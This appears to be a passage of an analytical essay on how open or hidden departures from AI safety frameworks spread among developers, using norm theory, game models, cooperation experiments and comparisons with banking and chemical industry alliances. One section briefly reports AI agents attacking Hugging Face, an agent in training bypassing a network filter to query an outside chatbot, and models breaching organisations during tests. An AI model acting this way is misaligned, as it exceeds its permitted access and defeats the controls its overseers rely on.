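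Outsiders can't observe what a company would have done without the costs, so they have to look at similar cases in which the costs were different. For example, PPC Land reported that Meta signed another EU code, on labelling AI-generated content, in July 2026. This suggests that Meta has no general objection to European codes, and fits its claim that something in the 2025 code was wrong. It also fits the simpler explanation that labelling is cheaper. Meta could settle the matter by naming the measures it rejects and saying whether it would still reject them if they cost nothing.

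The second question is easier to apply, because companies comment on each other. Suppose a rival had removed most of its technical staff from its list of possible thieves eight days before a launch, and called the change minor. If a paragraph in a changelog would have satisfied Anthropic, it can fairly ask others to be satisfied with its own. If Anthropic would have wanted to know how many employees were involved and what had prompted the change, it should have published that information about its own change.

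A company's argument can be right or wrong whether or not the company is sincere. Mistral gains commercially from its view of open models, but anyone can assess its argument without knowing its motives. Sincerity matters more when outsiders cannot see the evidence, as with the withheld disclosure. In such cases, they can look at how the developer generally treats dangerous details. If it publishes the methods behind attacks that its safeguards defeated, or that worked only on a rival's model, but cites the need for secrecy when its own safeguards fail, outsiders have good reason to doubt that it is worried about attackers.

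## How one developer's deviation can change what the others do

Rivals can respond to a developer's deviation whether or not its reasons were sincere. When Google publishes a safety report late or Anthropic drops a pledge, other companies learn how a leading developer behaves under pressure, and some may follow their own rules less strictly. Whether they do depends on why they were following those rules.

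### Two expectations behind a social norm

In *The Grammar of Society* (2006), the philosopher Cristina Bicchieri defines a social norm as a rule that people prefer to follow on two conditions. They must expect enough other people to follow it (an empirical expectation) and believe that enough other people expect them to follow it (a normative expectation). Queuing for a bus is an example. Most people wait their turn if others are waiting and would disapprove of anyone who pushed in, but the same people push in at a stop where everyone else does.

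Someone who would not steal even if everyone around her did is following a moral rule, not a social norm in Bicchieri's sense, because her preference does not depend on what others do. A developer can hold a safety rule in the same way. Anthropic says it will keep some of its rules regardless of what other developers do. If it means this literally, a rival's deviation should not affect its Risk Reports or its ASL-3 protections, but it could affect whether Anthropic ever adopts the stronger safeguards that it only recommends to the industry.

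Depending on its kind, a deviation can weaken the expectation that developers will comply, the expectation that they should, or both. A developer that admits a breach and apologises gives others reason to doubt that it will comply next time, but it also affirms that it should have complied. Meta's refusal to sign the European code had nearly the opposite effect. Meta had never promised to follow the code, so few had expected it to comply, but the refusal showed other developers that a large company thought the code went too far. A company that leaves a commitment because it thinks the rule is worthless weakens both expectations.

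When a developer invokes a competitor clause, others become less likely to expect it to comply, but it also implies that everyone should follow the rule if the others do. If a company revises a rule before it applies, nobody's conduct changes yet, but rivals will expect less of the company when its models reach the threshold. When OpenAI said that GPT-4.1 did not need a system card, it did not change the rule for frontier models, but it made it less clear which models the rule covered. Covert deviation does not weaken the expectation that a developer will comply, or the expectation that it should, until somebody discovers it.

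### When news about a rival changes a developer's choice

Two developers must each decide whether to hold back a model until its safeguards are ready, without knowing what the other will do. The table shows how much one developer values each outcome, counting everything it cares about, including safety. The other developer's position is the same.

| | The other restrains | The other proceeds |
|---|---|---|
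| This developer restrains | 4 | 0 |
| This developer proceeds | 3 | 2 |

Game theorists call this an assurance game. Both developers like mutual restraint best, but each does worst if it holds back alone, because it loses customers while its rival's model remains dangerous.

Let *p* be the probability that the other developer restrains. Restraint is then worth 4*p* on average, and proceeding is worth 3*p* + 2(1 − *p*), or 2 + *p*. Restraint is the better choice only if *p* is greater than two thirds. A developer that puts the probability at 0.8 will restrain, because 3.2 is more than 2.8. If it then hears that the other developer has dropped a related safety rule and lowers its estimate to 0.6, it will proceed, because restraint is now worth 2.4 and proceeding 2.6. Only its estimate has changed, and it would still prefer that both developers restrain.

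If proceeding alone is worth 5 instead of 3, the game becomes a prisoner's dilemma. Proceeding is now worth 2 + 3*p*, which is more than 4*p* for any probability *p*, so the news about the rival doesn't change which choice is better for the developer. It would have proceeded anyway, so blaming the rival's deviation is an excuse. The news can matter again if the two developers face the same choice many times, since each may then restrain itself for as long as the other does.

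Bicchieri argues that a social norm can turn a prisoner's dilemma into a game in which people want to cooperate if others will. Suppose a developer that proceeds while the other restrains incurs a penalty *c* in lost trust, departing staff and bad conscience. There is no penalty if both proceed, because few people blame a company for breaking a rule that nobody keeps. Proceeding alone is worth 5 − *c*, and restraint is better if *p* is greater than 2/(1 + *c*). With a penalty of 2, the required probability is two thirds, as in the assurance game. With a penalty of 1.5, it rises to 0.8. With a penalty of 1 or less, restraint is never the better choice, however confident the developer is that the other will restrain.

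An open deviation can therefore undermine restraint even if developers remain as confident in one another as before. If a company persuades employees and customers across the industry that a rule is pointless, it lowers the penalty for everyone who breaks it. A rival that puts *p* at 0.75 would hold back if the penalty were 2 but proceed if it were 1.5.

### How one departure can set off others

With more than two developers, the outcome depends on how many others must depart before each one follows. Granovetter (1978), in *Threshold Models of Collective Behavior*, called this number a person's threshold. He imagined a crowd of 100 people whose thresholds for joining a riot run from 0 to 99, with one person at each number. The person with threshold 0 breaks a window, the person with threshold 1 joins in, and so on until all 100 are rioting. If the person with threshold 1 had a threshold of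 2 instead, nobody would join the first rioter.

The same thing can happen with five developers that have agreed to run an expensive test. If their thresholds are 0, 1, 2, 3 and 4, the first developer drops the test unprompted and the others follow one at a time until nobody runs it. If the second developer's threshold is 2 instead of 1, the average threshold rises only from 2 to 2.2, but the first developer is the only one to drop the test. A journalist who saw just the results might describe the first industry as cynical and the second as principled with one bad member, although the developers' thresholds are nearly identical in both. Granovetter warned against inferring the dispositions of a group's members from the group's behaviour.

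Outsiders seldom know a company's threshold, but competitor clauses offer a clue. One careless rival can be enough to let OpenAI adjust its requirements or to end Anthropic's duty to delay a model. Neither company has said it would then automatically loosen its safeguards, so the clauses show only the earliest point at which it might follow. If many developers adopt similar clauses, however, many could end up with a threshold of 1. If one company has a threshold of 0 and four have a threshold of 1, the first company's deviation leads all the others to deviate. Raising one of those four thresholds to 2 would not prevent this, because the other three companies would still follow the first.

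Real companies do not switch at an exact number. In *Threshold Models of Collective Behavior II* (2020), Macy and Evtushenko let simulated people act early or late by chance, with early action more likely as the group gets closer to their threshold. They found that a gap in the sequence of thresholds then matters less, because somebody eventually moves early and restarts the cascade. The effect is stronger in large groups. At one noise level they used, a person in a crowd of 100 who is waiting for one more participant has a 45% chance of joining in the next round anyway. In a group of five developers, where one company is a fifth of the group, the same formula gives a developer waiting for one more participant only about a 2% chance.

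A gap between thresholds can therefore keep defection from spreading through a small industry for a long time, but a mistake could still set it off. With thresholds of 0, 2, 2, 3 and 4, only the first developer drops the test. If a developer with threshold 2 then misses a test because of a scheduling error, and its rivals mistake this for a second defection, the other three will drop the test too. The developer that made the error can prevent this by promptly explaining it and running the test late.

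### Experiments on following other people's example

*Are people conditionally cooperative?* (Fischbacher, Gächter and Fehr, 2001) reports an experiment on how people respond to each other's conduct when money is at stake. In groups of four, 44 students at the University of Zurich each had 20 tokens to keep or put into a common project. Each token in the project paid 0.4 tokens to every member, so it earned the group 1.6 tokens but returned only 0.4 to the contributor. A student who cared only about money would therefore contribute nothing, whatever the others did.

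Each student filled in a table with how much they would contribute for each possible average contribution by the other three. They played only once, so nobody could gain from building a reputation. Half of them, 22 students, gave more when the others gave more. Thirteen entered zero for every average. Six roughly matched the others up to ten tokens and then gave less as the others gave more, and three fitted none of these patterns. Thöni and Volk (2018), in *Conditional cooperation*, combined 17 replications with more than 7,000 observations and found that the original results largely held up.

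In terms of money, the students faced a prisoner's dilemma, but half of them behaved as though they were in an assurance game. Most of these conditional cooperators contributed slightly less than the others did, and only about 12% of their entries were higher than the contribution they were responding to. If everyone in a group gives 80% of what the others gave last time, an average contribution of ten tokens falls to eight, then to 6.4, and after ten rounds to about one, even though nobody has refused to contribute. Fischbacher and Gächter (2009), in *Social Preferences, Beliefs, and the Dynamics of Free Riding*, attributed the decline of cooperation in repeated games to this habit. Safety testing could decline in the same way if each developer allowed a little less time for it than its rivals did.

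In the Zurich experiment, each student's contribution affected what the others earned. *Social proximity and the erosion of norm compliance* (Bicchieri, Dimant and colleagues, 2022) studied the influence of example without that complication. In its experiment, 842 students at the University of Pennsylvania made 20 decisions about a charity of their choice. The student and the charity each started every round with 100 units, worth $10. The student could give units to the charity, take units from it, or do neither. Her choice had no effect on any other student's earnings or charity. In a separate survey, students rated taking from the charity as the least appropriate choice, yet more than 40% of participants took from it in the first round.

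Students who learned nothing about the decisions of others in their group behaved about the same throughout. In other groups, each student could see what the one or three other members had done, and students took an average of 21.9 units more per round than they had at first. For every unit the others had taken on average, a student gave the charity about 0.24 units less in the next round. Seeing others give had no measurable effect.

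Among students who had given in the first round, donations fell by 51.2 units when they could observe others, compared with 13.1 when they could not. Students who had taken money from the start hardly changed their behavior. In an additional experiment with 174 students, Bicchieri and colleagues found evidence that watching others take also makes taking seem less inappropriate. Bad examples can thus weaken both people's expectation that others will follow a norm and their belief that others think they should follow it.

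The erosion was much weaker in a third set of groups, in which students also saw whether the others had correctly answered a question about Philadelphia's baseball team. These students took only 7.5 units more than at first. They still followed bad examples, but they also followed good ones, giving about 0.2 units more for each unit the others gave. The researchers think that sharing even a trivial trait made students feel part of a group. They acknowledge that they did not run a version with randomly assigned labels, which would have ruled out the possibility that students were simply responding to having more information.

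Participants saw only how much others gave or took, so none of these experiments tested whether an explanation makes others less likely to copy a violation. An older field experiment comes closer. In *The Mindlessness of Ostensibly Thoughtful Action* (1978), Ellen Langer, Arthur Blank and Benzion Chanowitz had a researcher ask people at a university photocopier to let her go first. When she had five pages, 60% agreed if she gave no reason and 94% if she said she was in a rush. Saying only that she had to make copies worked almost as well. When she had 20 pages, 24% agreed if she gave no reason or said only that she had to make copies, and 42% if she said she was in a rush.

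People may therefore look more closely at a reason when the violation burdens them more. That would be reassuring about safety norms. But Langer and her colleagues measured whether people tolerated a queue-jumper, not whether they later jumped queues themselves. A rival might accept a developer's explanation and still copy its conduct, particularly if the explanation would also apply to the rival. One could test this by repeating the charity experiment and letting some of the people who take money explain why. If a good reason softens the effect, students who read the explanation should take less afterwards than those who see only the amount.

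### From students to companies

The experimenters decided at random who could observe others, so they could conclude that the bad examples caused the decline. Establishing cause is much harder with AI companies. If two developers loosen their rules in the same spring, one may have copied the other, or both may have responded to the same new competitor.

But the students faced very different choices from developers. They could gain at most $10 by taking from the charity, and the researchers carried out only one person's decision in each session of 12 to 18 people. A developer stands to gain far more by breaking a norm, and its decision usually passes through several people who have to give reasons for it. The students also could not negotiate, hire lawyers or rebuke each other. Developers can do all of this over several years, and signatories to a joint commitment may also owe it to each other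 to comply.

The percentages are even less reliable for predicting what a handful of firms will do. A group of five people picked at random from a population in which 30% never contribute has an 83% chance of including at least one free rider. But the leading developers are not a random sample, and one chief executive's temperament may matter more than the average behavior of 7,000 students.

It is also unclear which of the charity groups developers resemble most. Their researchers attend the same conferences and often move between companies, so developers may be more like the students who knew they had something in common. If so, good examples might spread too, and the 11 companies that published safety frameworks after Anthropic did are some sign of this. But the students were not competing, and a company that gains customers when its rival holds back has a motive to overlook the rival's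 good example.

### Open and hidden deviations

When a developer deviates openly, every rival learns of it at once and knows that the others have too. In a threshold model, an open deviation counts toward rivals' thresholds immediately, while a hidden one counts only once someone discovers it. A developer that secretly skips a test may do less harm to the norm than one that announces it, provided that nobody ever finds out. But secrecy leaves rivals to accept the disadvantages of restraint in the false belief that everyone is restraining, and people outside the companies take no precautions against a danger they do not know about.

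Openness about deviations makes silent developers easier to trust, but only if such openness is customary. Suppose 30 of 100 developers are breaking a rule. If none of them admits it, rivals can be only 70% confident that any one developer is complying, barely above the two thirds needed in the assurance game. If 27 of the 30 admit it, only three of the 73 silent developers are in breach, so rivals can be about 96% confident that each silent developer is complying.

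When rivals discover that a developer has covertly broken a commitment, they lose some of their confidence that the others are keeping theirs. They learn that silence is weaker evidence of compliance than they thought, so they have reason to doubt even developers that did nothing wrong. After an open deviation, rivals have less reason to suspect the rest, although they may still expect others to follow the deviator's example.

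### Disputing a rule's scope or its worth

Scholars of international relations disagree about whether every public challenge weakens a norm. In *Things We Lost in the Fire* (2013), Nicole Deitelhoff and Lisbeth Zimmermann argue that this depends on the kind of challenge, and they distinguish disputes about how a norm applies from disputes about whether it is valid at all. People who argue about application accept the norm and ask whether it covers a particular case and what it requires there. Such arguments are normal, because no rule-writer can foresee every situation, and they often make the rule more precise.

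One of their examples is the responsibility to protect, which UN member states endorsed in 2005. Under this norm, a state must protect its people from genocide and similar crimes, and other states should step in if it fails. After a cyclone struck Myanmar and its military rulers rejected foreign help, France's foreign minister argued that the norm applied. Other governments disagreed. The dispute clarified that the norm does not generally cover natural disasters unless a government is responsible for massive harm to its people. Hardly anybody questioned the responsibility to protect itself.

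The ban on commercial whaling fared worse. The International Whaling Commission agreed to it in 1982, with exceptions for indigenous communities and science, and commercial whaling had stopped by the end of the decade. But according to Deitelhoff and Zimmermann, opponents weakened the ban by moving from arguing about how it applied to arguing that it was wrong. Japan left the commission in 2019 and resumed commercial whaling.

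In *International Norm Disputes* (2023), Zimmermann, Deitelhoff and colleagues compared six norms, including these two, the prohibition of torture, and the historical norms on privateering and the slave trade. They found that norms tended to weaken when challengers attacked their core claims, and to stay robust when challengers disputed only how to apply them and the dispute did not become permanent. Six cases are too few to establish a general law. The review chapter *Theories of Norm Strength and Erosion in International Relations* also notes that scholars have often reached competing conclusions because they measure a norm's strength in different ways.

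The distinction between disputing whether a norm applies and disputing whether it is valid is still useful for AI. When OpenAI said that GPT-4.1 was not a frontier model, and when Google called Gemini 2.5 Pro experimental, they disputed whether a reporting norm applied to those models. OpenAI disputed the validity of a rule when it stopped testing for large-scale persuasion before release. Anthropic's change in February 2026 was a mixture, because the company rejected the idea that one developer should pause alone but still argued for strong safeguards across the industry.

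Disputes about how a rule applies can still do harm. If every developer finds a reason why its own model is experimental, minor or not quite at the frontier, they can all keep endorsing a rule that no longer applies to any model. To prevent this, somebody has to settle each dispute in a way that binds the next developer. If Google and its critics had agreed in 2025 that opening a model to all users counts as deployment, the late report would at least have led to a clearer rule.

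Zimmermann and colleagues also found that in the four contemporary cases, whether challengers moved from disputing a rule's application to disputing its validity depended on whether international institutions' procedures were seen as fair. In the two historical cases, it depended on the challengers' power. If developers behave similarly, a company that had no part in writing a rule is more likely to reject it outright than to ask for an exception. Mistral's complaint about who decides what is safe is an objection of this kind, and a reason to give smaller developers a say in standards that others will expect them to meet.

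### Drift that nobody announces

Companies can also abandon a norm without deciding to. *The Challenger Launch Decision* (1996), by the sociologist Diane Vaughan, describes how this happens through the case of the space shuttle that broke apart in January 1986, killing its crew of seven. Engineers knew from earlier flights that hot gas was eroding the rubber seals in the booster rockets. Each time the shuttle returned safely, the people responsible became more willing to accept the damage. The night before the last launch, engineers warned that the seals might fail in freezing weather. By then they had to prove that the launch was unsafe, whereas earlier someone would have had to prove that it was safe.

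Vaughan called this the normalization of deviance. It can happen without anyone knowingly breaking a rule, since the managers who approved the launch followed the proper procedures and believed it was safe.

Barkett, Graham and colleagues (2026), in *The Normalization of Deviance in AI Development*, apply the idea to AI companies. They argue that competition makes safety work look like an obstacle, that each release without a disaster makes the existing precautions seem sufficient, and that warnings may not reach the people who decide. They also point out that developers largely define, carry out and enforce their own safety policies. In their view, a company can complete every step of its safety process and still drift towards failure.

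They concede that they cannot prove this is happening. Departures of safety researchers and repeated revisions of safety frameworks could be signs of drift, but also of organisations learning under difficult conditions. They propose to tell the two apart by timing. Revisions should follow new information about safety if companies are learning, and competitive events such as a rival's release if they are drifting.

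This test is promising, but its results will often be unclear, because the release of a powerful model both affects competition and brings new information about risk. Anthropic gave both kinds of reason for its 2026 revision, saying that its tests had become ambiguous and that pausing alone could backfire. Loosening a rule isn't decisive evidence either, since a company can learn that the rule was too strict. It would be more revealing to check whether companies also tighten rules in response to bad news, and whether they loosen them mostly in the weeks before a launch.

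A safety policy can gradually loosen even when every change is published. Anthropic published its small loosenings of 2024 and 2025, and none caused as much outcry as the end of the pause pledge. Each revision became the baseline for the next. A developer can counter this by comparing each new version of its policy with the original as well as the previous version, so that readers see the total change.

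### When open dissent strengthens a norm

An open breach gives others something definite to object to. Deitelhoff and Zimmermann suggest that an American breach of the ban on torture might even strengthen the ban if other states condemned the breach, or if the American government defended it as a valid exception. A government that calls its conduct an exception concedes that the rule normally applies. A state that tortures in secret avoids the condemnation and doesn't have to make that concession.

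The assurance game shows how the reaction to an open breach could outweigh the damage to a rival's confidence. Suppose a developer openly drops a safeguard, and a rival's confidence that others will restrain themselves falls from 0.8 to 0.6. With a penalty of 2 for proceeding while others show restraint, the rival would now proceed. But if customers, employees and governments react so strongly that the rival expects a penalty of 2.5, it will continue to show restraint, because restraint is worth 2.4 and proceeding only 2.3. If nobody reacts, the open breach only lowers the rival's confidence.

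The main objection is that publicly challenging a rule makes it look optional, even when most people reject the challenge. According to Deitelhoff and Zimmermann, the political scientist Ryder McKeown holds that a public challenge always weakens a norm somewhat, even if the norm's defenders do well. The charity experiment gives this view some support, because only bad examples spread among strangers. But the students had no chance to condemn anyone, and condemnation is how an open breach is supposed to strengthen a norm.

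Dissent can also improve a norm by exposing a bad rule. If developers keep running a worthless test, their staff may come to see safety testing in general as a formality, and a developer that switches to a harder test could restore some respect for safety testing. That developer should not assume that its rivals will copy the harder test, since the students who saw strangers being generous did not become more generous themselves. Rivals may notice only that a leading developer has stopped running the agreed test, which is another reason to seek their agreement before dropping it.

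## What followed open deviations in AI and in other industries

An open deviation can weaken a norm only if other companies were following it. AI companies made safety commitments to the White House in 2023, but public evidence that they kept them was patchy even before the best-known retreats began.

### Compliance before the retreats

*Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) scored the 16 signatories on 30 yes-or-no indicators drawn from the eight commitments, such as whether a company reports its model's limitations or has a programme to detect insider threats. Two researchers separately scored every company on every indicator. They agreed on 75.6% of the 480 scores, and the whole team settled the rest. A company earned a point only if its own published documents showed that it met the indicator. The researchers counted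 evidence up to 31 December 2024, a few months before Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro without a safety report and OpenAI loosened its framework.

The average score was 53.3% and the median 50%. OpenAI came first with 83.3%, followed by Anthropic with 80% and Google with 76.7%. Apple, which signed a year after the first group, came last with 13.3%. The seven companies that signed in July 2023 averaged 69%, and the eight that joined that September averaged 44.6%. Both groups had more than 15 months to publish something, so Wang and colleagues suspect the commitments were a better fit for the early signatories' existing practices.

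The companies did worst on protecting model weights, where 11 of the 16 scored zero and none met all three indicators. Wang and colleagues report this commitment's average score as 17% in one place and 22.9% in another, but the company scores they describe fit the lower figure. Only OpenAI and Anthropic earned the point for sharing information with the government, which they did through agreements that let a federal institute test their models.

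The 47% figure is not the share of promises that companies broke, because only one of the eight commitments, on public reporting, required them to publish anything. A company could guard its weights well, say nothing about it and score zero. The scores were also based on each company's flagship model, although the July 2023 text covered only models more powerful than the industry's frontier.

Other features of the method made the scores too generous. Companies that make no audio or image models got full marks for watermarking audio and images. Meta got a point for protecting children because of its work with child-safety organisations, even though encryption on its platforms prevents the detection of child sexual exploitation. A point also doesn't show that a company acted because of its promise. For example, all 16 companies reported what their models could do, which they would have wanted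 to advertise anyway.

The study gives a rough starting point. By the end of 2024, outsiders could confirm about half of what the signatories had promised, but they couldn't tell whether the signatories had neglected the rest or done it without disclosing it.

### Changes to safety frameworks, April 2025 to April 2026

Anthropic already had a competitor clause when OpenAI added one on 15 April 2025. Over the next five months, xAI and Google DeepMind also rewrote their frameworks while researchers at SaferAI, a nonprofit that rates companies' risk management, were studying them.

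*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) graded 12 companies' frameworks against 65 criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. The median score was 18%, and the highest, Anthropic's, was 34%. A company that adopted the best of the 12 frameworks' provisions for each criterion would have scored 54%, so the low scores can't be explained only by how new the science is.

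In February 2025, xAI committed to having outside testers check its safeguards and to notifying law enforcement immediately in some cases. In its August rewrite, xAI dropped the commitment to outside testing and wrote only that it "may" notify law enforcement.

Version 3.0 of Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework, from September 2025, was also less specific than the previous version. It no longer gave a doubling of the pace of AI progress as an example of dangerous acceleration, and mentioned only a substantial acceleration. It replaced the names of three internal councils with "appropriate governance function". Google also began letting staff justify a release by comparing the added risk with the risk competitors' models already posed.

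Stelling and colleagues found no clear justification for these changes. They accept that a company may have learned that an old commitment was badly designed, or may have simplified its public text while improving its internal practices. But without a list of the changes and the reasons for them, readers can't distinguish these cases from a retreat. Stelling and colleagues contrast these changes with Anthropic's February 2026 revision, which the company explained at length.

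Google did give some general reasons. *Strengthening our Frontier Safety Framework* (Flynn, King and Dragan, 2025) says that the company used lessons from earlier versions and "sharpened" its thresholds to pick out the most critical threats. It also announces stricter rules, including a new threshold for harmful manipulation and safety reviews before Google uses models that could greatly speed up AI research internally at large scale. A careful reader could find the loosened rules in what Google had published, but the announcement did not mention the missing benchmark or the missing councils.

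Anthropic dropped its pause pledge on 24 February 2026. Meta published a new framework on 7 April, and Google published version 3.1 of its own on 17 April. Google's update does not fit a pattern of steady decline. *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, a review by a staff member of GovAI, calls the update a "meaningful improvement". Google added thresholds that call for a response before a model could cause severe harm, and it raised its security standard for dangerous models to cover insiders and well-resourced criminal groups. But the review criticises the framework for not specifying who can block a release.

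### The Future of Life Institute's finding

In July 2026 the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) reported that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had "weakened or voided pledges to pause unilaterally". It added that reviewers thought this had undermined safety frameworks "across the board".

The index's seven reviewers graded nine companies on evidence up to 3 June. Each reviewer received a file on every company and gave letter grades in areas such as safety frameworks and governance, though not every reviewer graded every area. They could give more weight to the indicators they thought most important. The institute averaged the grades and kept the individual ones confidential.

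The summary presents the finding about pauses as the panel's conclusion, but the finding did not come from a vote or a count. It draws on two remarks, each of which the institute's detailed results attribute to one reviewer. One was that Anthropic had undermined other frameworks, and the other was that OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had also retreated.

The institute campaigns on catastrophic risks, and Axios noted that prominent members of the panel share its concerns. One of them, the computer scientist Stuart Russell, said companies now planned to release systems "even if it's demonstrably unsafe to do so". That is a harsh reading of clauses that let a company proceed when its rivals are no safer. Another, Sneha Revanur, runs Encode, whose staff member Nathan Calvin criticised Anthropic over the same revision.

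Anyone can check the finding against the companies' texts, which support it better for some companies than for others. Anthropic plainly gave up its pause pledge. OpenAI made its requirements easier to adjust, but its framework still provides for a halt to development when a model reaches the highest danger level. Google had less to give up, because its 2024 framework already allowed "additional protocols" instead of a pause. "Weakened" therefore fairly describes a trend among these companies, but "voided" suggests that they had all made firm promises.

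The same panel gave Anthropic a B- for its safety framework, the best grade of the nine companies. This is compatible with the finding about how companies have changed, because the grade reflects their current position.

### Imitation, shared pressure and learning

The companies that loosened their rules may have copied one another, responded separately to the same competition and politics, or discovered that the rules were flawed. The table lists evidence that could help distinguish these explanations.

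| Explanation | Evidence for it | Evidence against it |
|---|---|---|
| Imitation | Minutes or drafts in which a company cites a rival's change as a reason for its own | Records showing that a company began its change before the rival acted |
| Shared pressure | Companies restore a rule once a law or a verified agreement binds their rivals too | Companies with little commercial pressure loosen the rule just as much |
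| Learning | Changes follow new test results or incidents, and make some rules stricter | Companies loosen mainly the rules that are about to delay a product |

Outsiders have few internal documents, but some dates are public. Anthropic's Holden Karnofsky was already pushing for the company's revision two months before OpenAI announced its competitor clause, so the clause cannot have started Anthropic's change. It may have made the change easier for Anthropic's board to accept in 2026.

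The dates also count against the claim that Anthropic's retreat undermined safety frameworks generally, if that means other companies followed it. OpenAI had adopted its clause ten months before Anthropic's revision, and Google had begun allowing comparisons with competitors five months before. Only Meta's framework and Google's version 3.1 came later, six and seven weeks after the revision. Anthropic took a year to rewrite its framework, so Meta and Google had probably started work on theirs before they saw it, though they could still have changed a sentence at the last minute. The reviewer may instead have meant that Anthropic damaged the credibility of all such frameworks, which could be true even if nobody copied it.

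In April 2025, OpenAI stopped testing for large-scale persuasion before release, but its example did not spread. Five months later Google added a threshold for harmful manipulation, and in March 2026 Anthropic included the same risk in a separate framework that it wrote to comply with regulations. A likely reason is the European code of practice, a legal standard whose signatories must always consider harmful manipulation.

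Shared pressure explains more of the record. The companies that loosened their pause pledges compete for the same customers, and their rules increasingly refer to one another. According to the Future of Life Institute, Anthropic and OpenAI both announced in mid-2026 that they endorsed the option of slowing or pausing development, but only if well-funded companies in several countries, including the United States and China, stopped at the same time under verifiable terms. This position is consistent with still seeing the point of a pause but fearing to pause alone. However, announcing it requires little of a company while no such agreement exists.

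Learning explains some changes, such as Anthropic's response to biology tests that no longer gave clear answers. But it doesn't easily explain why the changes to pause pledges all weakened them. If companies had only been correcting mistakes, at least one would probably have found that its pledge was too weak. It also isn't obvious what xAI could have learned about AI risk that would justify making it optional, rather than required, to notify the police.

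Most plausibly, competition pushed several companies in the same direction, and they borrowed from one another in wording their revised policies. These causes are hard to separate even in principle, because a rival's looser policy is itself part of the competition. Four or five companies and a handful of revisions are also too few to separate them statistically.

### Restraint in August and September 2026

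The reviewers finished collecting evidence before OpenAI and Anthropic began to hold back some of their work. OpenAI paused training for two weeks in August after its agents attacked the model-sharing platform Hugging Face. According to the company's *Path to Astra* (2026), its largest planned run stayed on hold until 28 August.

OpenAI's broader September pause also covered the use of its most capable models with tools, such as internet access. Press Trust of India's *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* (2026) traces the decision to 20 September, when an agent in training got past a network filter and sent questions to an outside chatbot. OpenAI said it would resume training once it was confident it had additional safeguards, and did not tie this condition to its rivals' actions.

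Anadolu Agency's *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests* (2026) reports that Anthropic disclosed the breaches at the end of July and that they happened during misconfigured evaluations. A month later, Anthropic said in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) that it had halted external cybersecurity tests and paused its riskier training environments for several weeks.

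Both companies stopped some work for a few weeks, which is little evidence of whether either could sustain a pause of six months or a year. They also acted only after their models had caused trouble, whereas a pause pledge is supposed to take effect before that.

Reuters' *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (2026) says OpenAI dropped its plan to release GPT-6.1 Astra to the public in October because the model did not reliably stay within its limits in internal tests. If the report is accurate, OpenAI did not use competition as a reason to go ahead, even though its framework has a competitor clause.

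The clearest case of one developer following another towards more safety also came in September. In his essay *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Dario Amodei committed Anthropic to letting outside evaluators work inside the company, whether or not anyone else did the same. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, pledged to match this, according to ANI's *Sam Altman, Elon Musk endorse Dario Amodei's suggestion to slow pace of AI development* (2026). Because Altman was responding to a named rival's commitment, his pledge is much better evidence of imitation than anything in the history of the competitor clauses. Still, a developer gives up less by admitting evaluators than by delaying a model, and a pledge to admit them doesn't guarantee that inspections will happen.

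The companies have kept making shared promises since October. In November, OpenAI proposed common limits on the most powerful systems, and in December, the six signatories of the White House Accord accepted deadlines for audits. Neither step restores a company's pledge to pause regardless of what the others do.

### The Net-Zero Banking Alliance

Banks openly left the Net-Zero Banking Alliance in much quicker succession. A group of banks founded the alliance in 2021 with United Nations support. Members promised to cut the greenhouse gas emissions linked to their loans and investments to net zero by 2050. Membership peaked at nearly 150, according to AFP's *UN-backed climate banking alliance ceases operations* (2025).

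Goldman Sachs left the Net-Zero Banking Alliance in early December 2024, a month after Donald Trump won the presidential election. Within about five weeks, Wells Fargo, Citigroup, Bank of America, Morgan Stanley and JPMorgan had also left. Banks in Canada and other countries followed (ESG Dive, 2025). In April 2025 the alliance gave its members more flexibility, according to Argus Media's *Members vote to wrap up net zero banking initiative* (2025), but HSBC, Barclays and UBS left that summer. In August the alliance suspended its activities and asked the remaining members to vote on whether it should stop having members and only publish guidance. They agreed, and the alliance closed on 3 October 2025.

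The six American banks had a common reason to leave, so each might have left even if Goldman had stayed. Reuters' *UN-backed net-zero banking alliance ceases operations* (2025) mentions political pressure and allegations by some US lawmakers that membership breached antitrust rules. The departures may therefore not have been a cascade like the one in Granovetter's model, in which each departure brings the next bank to its threshold, although they look like one.

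The later exits are better evidence that each departure made others more likely. Banks in London or Zurich were less exposed to American politicians, although the largest do a lot of business in the United States. The alliance was also weaker by then. When the biggest lenders have left, an oil company that dislikes one bank's climate conditions can more easily borrow elsewhere, and the remaining members attract more of the criticism. A bank might therefore leave because others had left, even if its leaders' views on the climate had not changed.

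The alliance loosened its targets in April, but this concession probably failed because it didn't address the critics' complaint. Looser targets help a bank that finds the targets too demanding, but they do much less for a bank whose critics object to competitors making climate policy together, since it is still a member.

The end of the alliance also does not show that banks abandoned its aims. Bloomberg's *Bank Climate Group Formally Winds Down After Wall Street Exodus* (2025) reports that the guidance on setting targets would stay public and that banks could keep using it. The UN's wider finance network still had more than 500 banks and insurers at the end of the year, according to UNEP FI (2025), the UN body that runs it. To find out whether leaving changed the banks' conduct, one would have to compare their lending to polluting companies before and after they left, and do the same for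 banks that stayed.

The comparison with AI is closest for joint agreements such as the White House Accord, because developers that coordinate on safety also face antitrust complaints. But American politicians pressed banks to leave their alliance, whereas the president gathered the AI companies to sign the Accord, so a developer that left would be defying the White House. The administration could change its position, though, and an AI agreement that depends on political support could then lose members as quickly as the banks' alliance did.

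The comparison is weaker still for safety frameworks. Each one belongs to a single company, so Anthropic could rewrite its own without ending anyone else's, and California now requires large developers to have one. A bank that left in 2025 had also given up a target for 2050 and would have had years to change course before missing it, whereas a developer that drops a safeguard can release a dangerous model the next day.

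### Responsible Care

The American chemical industry's safety programme survived, but its members did not do better than companies that had stayed out. The industry's main trade association launched the programme, Responsible Care, in 1989, five years after a gas leak at a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people. *The prospects for industry self-regulation of environmental externalities* (Lenox, 2004) describes the programme as a response to the industry's poor public image.

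Trade associations seldom impose such codes. Jennifer Nash, who has studied them, explains that companies can get many of the benefits of an association's lobbying without joining, so associations have good reason not to burden their members. Codes have appeared mainly in industries that the public and the government consider unsafe or untrustworthy. AI developers were in a similar position when they made their first joint commitments.

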